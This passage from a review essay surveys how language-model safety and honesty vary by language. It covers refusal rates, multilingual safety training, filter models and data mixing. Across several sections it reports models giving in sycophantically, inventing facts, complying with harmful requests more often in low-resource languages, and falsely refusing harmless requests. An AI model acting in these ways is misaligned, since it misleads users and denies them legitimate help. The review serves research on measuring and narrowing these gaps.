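Meta safety-tuned Llama 3 for eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, so Aziz and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this explanation. Llama 3.1 refused an average of 69.2% of harmful requests in Hindi and Thai, and 70.0% in the five mid-resource languages that Meta did not list (Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Korean and Persian). Dutch was not listed either, but its refusal rate was higher than those of three listed languages (German, Italian and Spanish) and slightly lower than that of a fourth, French. Being on Meta's list therefore made little visible difference among languages with a fair amount of text. However, Meta may have used far fewer safety examples in Hindi and Thai than in English, and the comparison does not cover low-resource languages, because none were on the list.

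Safety training in English may carry over to other languages through the parts of a model that the languages share, as other skills do through the shared concept space. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for neurons that matter more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Languages that shared fewer of these neurons with English tended to have higher rates of unsafe responses. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only six languages besides English, and those with fewer shared neurons may also have had less text in pretraining.

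To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train copies of one pretrained model on refusals in different languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes such controlled experiments in 12 European languages, which test whether refusal training in a single language is enough. The same experiment in Amharic or Khmer would be more informative, because both pretraining text and safety examples are scarce in those languages.

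## Do honesty and values stay the same across languages?

Developers train assistants to correct users who are wrong, avoid inventing facts and treat moral and political questions fairly. How well assistants do these things varies with the language of the conversation, most of all in small open models. Researchers have not established how much of the variation comes from opinions in each language's text and how much comes from this training not carrying over between languages.

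### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of them in Arabic and 37 in Portuguese. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 in Arabic and 11 in English. These counts overstate sycophancy, because a model may also agree with an opinion that the evidence supports.

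*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger test. It covers six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, with 150 prompts per language on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities.

The models did not write any answers. In languages they know poorly, models often produce broken text, and a reader can't tell whether a garbled answer agrees with the user. The team instead prepared two answers to each prompt, one that accepted the user's premise and one that disagreed or refused. They then calculated how probable the model found each answer:

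score = [log *P*(token 1) + log *P*(token 2) + … + log *P*(token *N*)] / *N*

Dividing by the number of tokens, *N*, keeps a longer answer from scoring lower just because it is longer. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing answer scored higher. The last column of the table covers five languages that are almost absent from post-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

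| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 nearly absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did well in the middle group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The gap between the first and last columns was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones.

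However, a model that understood nothing would choose at random and score about 50%. The rates in the last column may therefore reflect more guessing rather than a stronger tendency to agree. On dangerous topics, several models exceeded 70% in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is too high for pure guessing. But those rates may be high because the agreeing answers contained more predictable phrases. Scoring the same pairs of answers after an unrelated prompt would test this.

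Shah and colleagues blame tokenizers that split words into many pieces. Their evidence is correlational, although they call it causal, and languages with many tokens per word also tend to have less training text, which could explain the same result. The method can't be used on most proprietary models, because their developers don't release the necessary probabilities.

### Giving in despite knowing the answer

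A model that changes its answer under pressure may have known the right answer or been guessing. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated these cases. They asked multiple-choice questions in six well-resourced languages and then challenged the models' answers, for example by saying that most people disagreed. The table shows how often models abandoned initially correct answers on 100 questions about common misconceptions.

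| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Qwen was most accurate in English but gave up correct answers far more often in English than in Japanese, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Qwen may have learned to defer from English post-training examples, in which case this flaw did not carry over to Japanese.

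When models changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct 40–45% of the time, so changing an answer isn't always a fault. Telling models to reason through English cut how often they abandoned correct answers by 16 to 34 percentage points. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut it by 13 to 33 points, so most of the benefit probably came from reasoning step by step, not from using English.

### Moral judgements

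*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on 847 personal dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. The models had to decide whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Each dilemma appeared in English and Chinese, and the researchers told the models to reason in one language or the other, which gave four combinations of input and reasoning language.

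On the Reddit stories, changing the language the models reasoned in shifted the share of narrators judged to be in the wrong by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5. The results for the Chinese stories were almost the same. More individual verdicts changed than these averages show, because some changes cancelled out. When the language changed, models changed between 16% and 37% of their verdicts on whichever set of stories they judged less consistently.

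In one case, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. A model condemned them in English and sided with them in Chinese. Most models were more lenient in Chinese, but they seem to have kept the same moral priorities. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as care, loyalty and equality predicted a harsh verdict, and the order of importance stayed much the same across languages (an average rank correlation of 0.88).

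That leniency may not come from Chinese values. The models' reasoning was only about a quarter as long in Chinese as in English, so it may have been less thorough. Li and colleagues also point out that people tend to judge more leniently when they use a foreign language.

### Political answers

Swiss referendums allow a direct comparison, because citizens vote on the same proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused to answer. Counting those refusals as no would lower the figure to about 48%.

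Most political requests are more open-ended than a yes-or-no vote. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A classifier trained on the passages for and against then placed the neutral ones on a scale between the two sides.

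Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, and the choice of model for only 12%. But systematic variation was just 12% of the total. Most of the rest came from the wording of the request. As a share of all variation,

language: 0.62 × 12% ≈ 7.4%

model: 0.12 × 12% ≈ 1.4%

No language leaned the same way on every topic, so developers can't correct for the effect with a single adjustment per language. A neutral passage's position is also relative to how strongly the model argues each side in that language. If a model argues against immigration more mildly in Thai than in English, its neutral Thai passages may appear to lean differently from its English ones even if they say the same thing.

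The 11 models shifted in similar ways, possibly because they learned from similar text. They also received the same translated prompts, so quirks in the translations could have shifted them all in the same way. Replacing one word with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.284, which suggests that wording explains only part of the effect. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) also found that differences between English, Spanish and French broadly remained across independent translations of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis.

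These shifts are usually small compared with the differences between ideologies. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), switching among 14 languages often moved models 0.5 to 0.8 points on the compass, but a model told to play a left-wing libertarian still answered like one. Answers about disputed territory can vary more with language. A 2024 study summarised in *We're Cooked!* (2026) found that models tended to favour the claims of the country whose language the user wrote in.

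### Hateful content in Persian and other languages

*Lost in Translation*, a July 2026 report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compares chatbots in English and Persian. In March, ADL asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran, ten times in each language. That makes 640 answers, although the report gives a total of 800.

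All four chatbots rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian than in English. One question used a common Persian insult that translates as "Jewlike". When asked in English, Gemini always called the term antisemitic, but in Persian it rarely did and mostly discussed national interests. Asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok flatly denied it in English, but one of its Persian answers denied it only "in the strictest sense".

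ADL distinguishes such differences in interpretation from gaps in knowledge. Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties in English, but treated American involvement as hypothetical in Persian. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. These gaps may have arisen because the chatbots searched the web more often for English questions, which would have little to do with their values.

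The report gives striking examples but few counts, so it doesn't show how large the average difference was. ADL's researchers also read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them.

Automatic filters for hateful posts have related problems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compares five open systems with native speakers in 11 languages, using hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording. The systems were worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart in 51 of 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. One system flagged harmless sentences most often in the same language in which it missed hateful ones most often.

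### Invented facts

Models also invent more facts in languages with less text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five open models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, invented at least one claim in up to 60% of its answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. Larger models generally did better. The rates come from automatic detectors trained on artificial errors, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

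*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), an earlier study of 11 open models in 30 languages, corrected its hallucination estimates for detectors' mistakes. For example, if a detector flags 100 words, about 60 of them correctly, and catches three-quarters of all hallucinated words, the true number is about 60 / 0.75 = 80. The corrected estimates were higher for smaller models and for models that cover more languages, as the curse of multilinguality would predict.

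Some of these errors may be detectable from the model's internal states. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that models' factual accuracy dropped sharply from English to lower-resource languages, but that detectors often lost much less accuracy. Detectors that used internal states worked best. Models may therefore have some internal signal of uncertainty in Bengali or Urdu that doesn't appear in their answers.

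### Refusing harmless requests

How often a model refuses harmless requests depends on the model as well as the language. In *IndicSafe*, one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts, while Qwen and Llama models refused around 22–33% in most languages. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study that found no clear difference between English and African languages. In another study it cites, five models translated criminal-law rulings into English, French, German and Italian. Two of the models often refused, at rates that varied by language. The researchers attributed this variation to each model's alignment (its training to behave as intended) rather than the languages.

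Particular words can trigger these refusals even in well-resourced languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests to rewrite hateful text politely. The refusal rate was elevated for Spanish, and more than 30% of the Spanish texts that Qwen 2.5 refused contained swear words. In German, Korean and Chinese, the share was only 2–7%, so swearing explains few of the refusals there.

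### Learned opinions or lost training?

A model might criticise a policy in English and defend it in Turkish. The Turkish text it was trained on may defend the policy more often, or post-training may have taught it to be balanced only in English. Both can be true, because the model may still express opinions learned from Turkish text if post-training didn't correct them in Turkish.

Comparing models before and after post-training helps to separate the two. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven families of small open models. The models read about invented conflicts and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral in English. Post-training moved six of the seven towards the outlook of their developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1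 in favour of China. That preference came from post-training, or at least did not show before it.

Switching the prompt from English to Chinese already raised China's score in all seven models before post-training, by an average of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The average was 0.52 after post-training, but the difference was not statistically significant. A small shift before post-training is consistent with models learning opinions from Chinese text, though machine translation of the scenarios could also have caused it. One of the seven models almost never gave a valid answer before post-training, so its score means little.

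If models learn a community's opinions from its text, their answers in that language should also resemble what its members believe. Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether the differences they found between languages followed cultural values, and found no match beyond chance. This is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but the text in a language may not represent its speakers well.

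Researchers could investigate sycophancy in Turkish by testing a model with users who hold opposite opinions. The model should agree with one side and disagree with the other if it learned a view from Turkish text, but it would agree with both if its honesty training had not carried over. The most direct experiment would be to train copies of one model, varying the opinions in the Turkish pretraining text for some copies and the amount of Turkish post-training for others.

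### Which differences are acceptable?

Some answers should vary because laws, manners and institutions differ. Advice on renting a flat or addressing a teacher can be right in one country and wrong in another. Making answers in every language match the English ones could also impose the norms of the people who wrote the English training examples. ADL acknowledges that its analysis uses a Western framework and says it does not want developers to police ordinary Persian. Li and colleagues regard consistency as a safety requirement in some settings and local adaptation as appropriate in others.

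But language is a poor guide to which norms apply. Spanish speakers live under the laws of more than 20 countries, and a person writing in Persian may be in Tehran or Los Angeles. A model should adapt to the place and situation the user asks about. The Swiss results show the problem with adapting to language alone, because all four language groups were voting on the same proposals.

The case for consistency across languages is strongest for honesty and protection from harm. Whether a medicine is dangerous during pregnancy does not depend on the language of the question, and a model that corrects a false belief about the medicine in English should not confirm that belief in Khmer. Users rarely see what the model would have told them in another language, and Amayuelas and colleagues point out that speakers of lower-resource languages are the least likely to be able to compare answers.

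## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Training a model on more text in a language narrows the gap, as does safety training in several languages. Translating requests into English helps some weaker models. All three methods have drawbacks. More training on one language leaves less room for others, and safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Better tokenizers also help, though mainly by lowering costs.

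### Getting more text

The cheapest way to get more text in a low-resource language is to machine-translate it from English. Stanford HAI warns that such text may be imprecise and miss cultural context. Translated text also covers what English speakers write about, so a model could learn Swahili grammar from it without learning much about Kenya. Working with native speakers throughout gives more accurate and representative data, but is slower and costs more.

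Filtering can make translated training data more useful. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Paul and colleagues, who used a large Llama model to translate post-training examples into Hindi while leaving code, formulas and web addresses unchanged. Training on 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones.

### Raising a language's share of training

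A developer can also show the model the existing text in a language more often. The usual method is temperature sampling, which sets each language's share of training to

share of language *L* = *n*(*L*)^(1/τ) / Σ *n*(*k*)^(1/τ)

Here *n* is the amount of text in a language, the sum runs over all languages *k*, and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, each language's share equals its proportion of the corpus, and higher temperatures make the shares more equal. The table is for an invented corpus with 90 billion tokens of English, 9 billion of Hindi and 1 billion of Khmer, and a model that reads 100 billion tokens in total.

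| τ | English | Hindi | Khmer | Times the model reads the Khmer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 1.21 | 85.2% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% | 7.4 |
| 3.3 | 57.0% | 28.4% | 14.6% | 14.6 |

*Equity with Efficiency* (2026) used a temperature of 1.21 for a mix of eleven languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including English. This lowered English's share from 94.3% to 89.7%, the same as its share of Llama 2's training data.

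At high temperatures, the model trains on the same Khmer text many times, with less benefit each time, and on less English and Hindi text. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares temperatures of 1.43 and 3.33 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The higher temperature reduced perplexity in a low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22 but raised it in one high-resource language from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about high-resource languages, so they decided against giving low-resource ones extra weight.

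In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested how this choice affects models that cover many languages. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. With natural shares, adding languages barely changed how well the models predicted English or the languages already included. At a temperature of 3.3, going from 25 to 400 languages raised perplexity by about 3% in English and by up to about 10% in the other languages. The team partly blames too much repetition of noisy text in very low-resource languages. The original languages also got less text, and perplexity rose less when the team kept the amount of text in those languages fixed.

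Cutting the amount of English is not always necessary. In smaller models trained on a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages began to fall once English made up more than about 40%. But when the training data kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even a 60% English share did not reduce performance in those languages. The amount of text in the other languages mattered more than their share. This helps developers with a large computing budget, but not languages that have little text.

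Another approach is to introduce languages in stages. *mmBERT* (2025), a model for analysing text, was trained first on 60 languages, then on 110 and finally on 1,833, with more equal shares at each stage. This avoids repeating scarce text too many times. Foroutan and colleagues also introduced languages in stages, but their models ended up predicting non-English text about equally well whatever the order.

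### Further training on one language

A developer who can't afford to train a model from scratch can continue training an English-centred one on the language they need. Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues' Swahili mathematics model began this way.

The main risk is that the model forgets some of its English. In the staged experiments, Foroutan and colleagues found that performance in earlier languages got worse each time new ones were added, then recovered, but the earlier languages had stayed in the training mix. A model further trained only on Swahili has no such chance to recover, so it makes sense to keep some English in the mix. This may not prevent all the damage. When OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's post-training, doing so only partly restored the model's ability to translate from French.

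Further training can also weaken safety. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which models became less safe after learning a new or invented language, even though the training data was harmless. A developer who adapts a model to Hausa should therefore retest its refusals in both English and Hausa.

### Models for many languages or one region

Stanford HAI distinguishes three kinds of language model. Some cover more than 100 languages and come mostly from large American companies, regional models cover 10 to 20 languages, and others cover only one. Academics, governments and nonprofits in poorer countries build many of the regional models.

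A model for many languages needs enough capacity for all of them. One way to add capacity is a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several alternative networks, called experts, and the model selects which to use for each token. Adding experts lets the model store more without much more computation per token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 small models on 1 to 200 languages. Going from 12 languages to 200 made predictions worse in the original 12, even when the amount of training text in each of those 12 stayed the same. With 32 experts, this decline was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model with the same computation per token.

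This approach requires more memory. The largest model Dag and colleagues trained used 1.15 billion parameters for each token but had to store 21.23 billion. They also found that a larger model could restore average performance after languages were added, but still perform worse on many of the original languages than before.

Regional models avoid much of this competition between languages, but may do poorly outside their region. The Indian model Sarvam-M, for example, was far more sycophantic in languages such as Khmer and Lao than in a group that included Hindi and Tamil.

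Covering many languages does not make a model equally safe in all of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* tests Apertus, a Swiss open model designed for many languages. On one set of harmful requests, its 70-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of the English originals and 14.2% of the translations. For Llama 3.3, which is the same size, the rates were 6.7% and 5.6%.

### Translating the request into English

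A user can tell a model to translate a question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Beibitkhan tested this with the same eight models and 50 questions in Kazakh and Mongolian. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 2.2 points higher in Kazakh and 4.3 points higher in Mongolian than when they answered directly. The five English-centred models scored 1.1 and 0.7 points lower, perhaps because they could already use what they had learned in English. With so few questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

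*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports a similar split by model size. A separate model translated everyday writing tasks into English, then translated the answers back. This made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers more fluent and correct in less-resourced European languages, according to a judge model. The 70-billion-parameter version gained little.

Translation should help most when a model understands a language but reasons poorly in it, as Barua and colleagues' small Qwen model did in Telugu. If the model doesn't understand the language, its translation will be unreliable, and so will the reasoning and answer based on it.

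Even a good translation loses some information. German has a formal "you", *Sie*, and an informal one, *du*. Both become "you" in English, so a polite letter to a landlord could sound too informal when translated back into German. A question about local law or customs may also lose the words that show which country it concerns.

Translating requests for a safety check has similar risks. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translation can change or remove the part of a request that shows harmful intent. But checking requests in their original language may be worse. Bell and colleagues (2025), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that translating text into English and checking it for toxicity worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

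### Safety training in several languages

Developers often teach refusals with preference training, using pairs of answers to the same request. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β × [*g*(preferred) − *g*(rejected)]), where *g*(answer) = log [*P*(answer) / *P*₀(answer)]

*P* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, *P*₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The result gets smaller as the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful answer becomes less probable.

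Pairs like these are scarce outside English, partly because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this problem by replacing the harmful phrase in each request with a blank, having a model translate the now harmless sentence, and then filling the blank in the new language. The template "How do I hide [item] from my flatmate?" could become a harmful request about a stolen passport or a harmless one about a birthday present. Training on the harmless versions teaches a model not to refuse a request just because of its form.

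Four small models were trained first on examples of good answers and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). The training set covers 44 languages, and the safety tests cover up to 60. The table shows the results before and after both steps.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
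| Olmo 3 (7B) | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Apertus (8B) | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 (8B) | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |

All four models became safer but lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics. The loss may come from the general instructions included in the training rather than from the safety training itself, and the paper suggests that the poor quality of those instructions may be the reason. Training the same models on the general instructions alone would show how much of the loss comes from them.

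The effect on harmless requests varied. Olmo refused many more of them, while both Apertus models refused fewer. These refusal rates may be too high, because people who checked a sample agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of cases.

### Using English as the teacher

Other methods use a model's behaviour in English to train it in other languages. *MPO* (2025) measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in its strongest language, then trains it to prefer safe answers as strongly in others. If the preference scored 5 in English and 1 in Swahili, training would push the Swahili score towards 5. MPO made Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 safer than earlier methods did, without reducing their general ability across languages.

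*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) needs even less data because the model learns from its own outputs. It requires translated requests in ten languages but no answers from people or other models. Sparse weight editing needs no training. Lemofouet and colleagues calculate a change to a small set of weights so that harmful requests in low-resource languages produce activations closer to those the model already treats as unsafe. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, this reduced unsafe answers with little effect on general reasoning. Resetting the refusal threshold inside the model takes similarly little compute.

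These methods can only work if the model understands the request well enough to connect it with what it learned in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that this connection was weak in languages such as Twi and Hausa. The methods could also carry mistakes the model makes in English into other languages, so they would be a poor fit for models such as Grok that are least safe in English.

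Training on a stronger model's outputs can also make a model easier to attack. In a study cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, researchers trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Including the ambiguous refusals raised the rate of successful attacks by up to 16.6 points.

### Filter models

A developer can also leave the assistant unchanged and have a separate model check requests and answers for harmful content. Two such models are PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119. Much of their non-English training data is machine-translated, so they may do worse on text written by native speakers.

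*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests this with sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The hateful sentences contain no slurs or swear words, while the harmless ones resemble hate speech, for example by quoting it to criticise it. The table shows the errors of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and of PolyGuard in four of the 11 languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
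|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters missed far more hateful sentences in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, although Arabic and Hindi are among PolyGuard's 17 languages. Both filters also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, so testing them only on harmless sentences would be misleading.

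The test was hard and fell outside the filters' main purpose of checking requests to chatbots, so their error rates in normal use are probably lower. The researchers also work for or advise a company that develops competing technology, but they tested only open systems on public sentences, so others can check the results.

Local training data seems to help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore trained on local text, including text that mixes English with other languages. It outperformed commercial filters across 17 tests, and adding carelessly translated data made it worse. But a filter like this needs new data for each place, and the developer has to run a second model for every conversation.

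### Do a few languages of safety training cover the rest?

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests this in 12 European languages. The experiments start with two Llama models whose refusals had been disabled and use DPO to train them to refuse again. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models answered, averaged over six better-resourced languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six less-resourced ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

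| Languages in training | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, less-resourced | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, less-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Training in English alone removed most unsafe answers in every language, but training in all 12 languages worked much better for the larger model. That model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12.

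After English-only training, the share of the smaller model's answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Its results therefore support training only in English less well than they seem to. None of the training options made much difference to general knowledge.

The paper concludes that English training alone is not enough. However, the English-only set had 2,889 examples and the full set had 34,668, so the model trained on the full set may have benefited from more examples as well as more languages. Training a model on 34,668 English examples would separate the two effects. Meta had also safety-trained the models before their refusals were disabled, so a little English training may have revived what they had learned in other languages.

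The choice of training language matters too. Separate runs trained the 8-billion-parameter model in one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each. The model then answered an average of 2.5% of harmful requests across all 12 languages after training in English, 3.5% after French, 8.1% after Polish and 20.8% after Latvian. A developer who can train in only one language should therefore probably choose one the model knows well.

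Other studies find that safety training in some languages carries over to others. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety improved almost as much in languages left out of the training as in those included. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that models that handle text and images became safer in new languages after training in English that changed only the neurons shared between languages. But Lemofouet and colleagues' review cites earlier evidence that safety training mainly helps in languages that were well represented in pretraining. Safety training in a few languages may therefore protect speakers of Slovenian much better than speakers of Twi.
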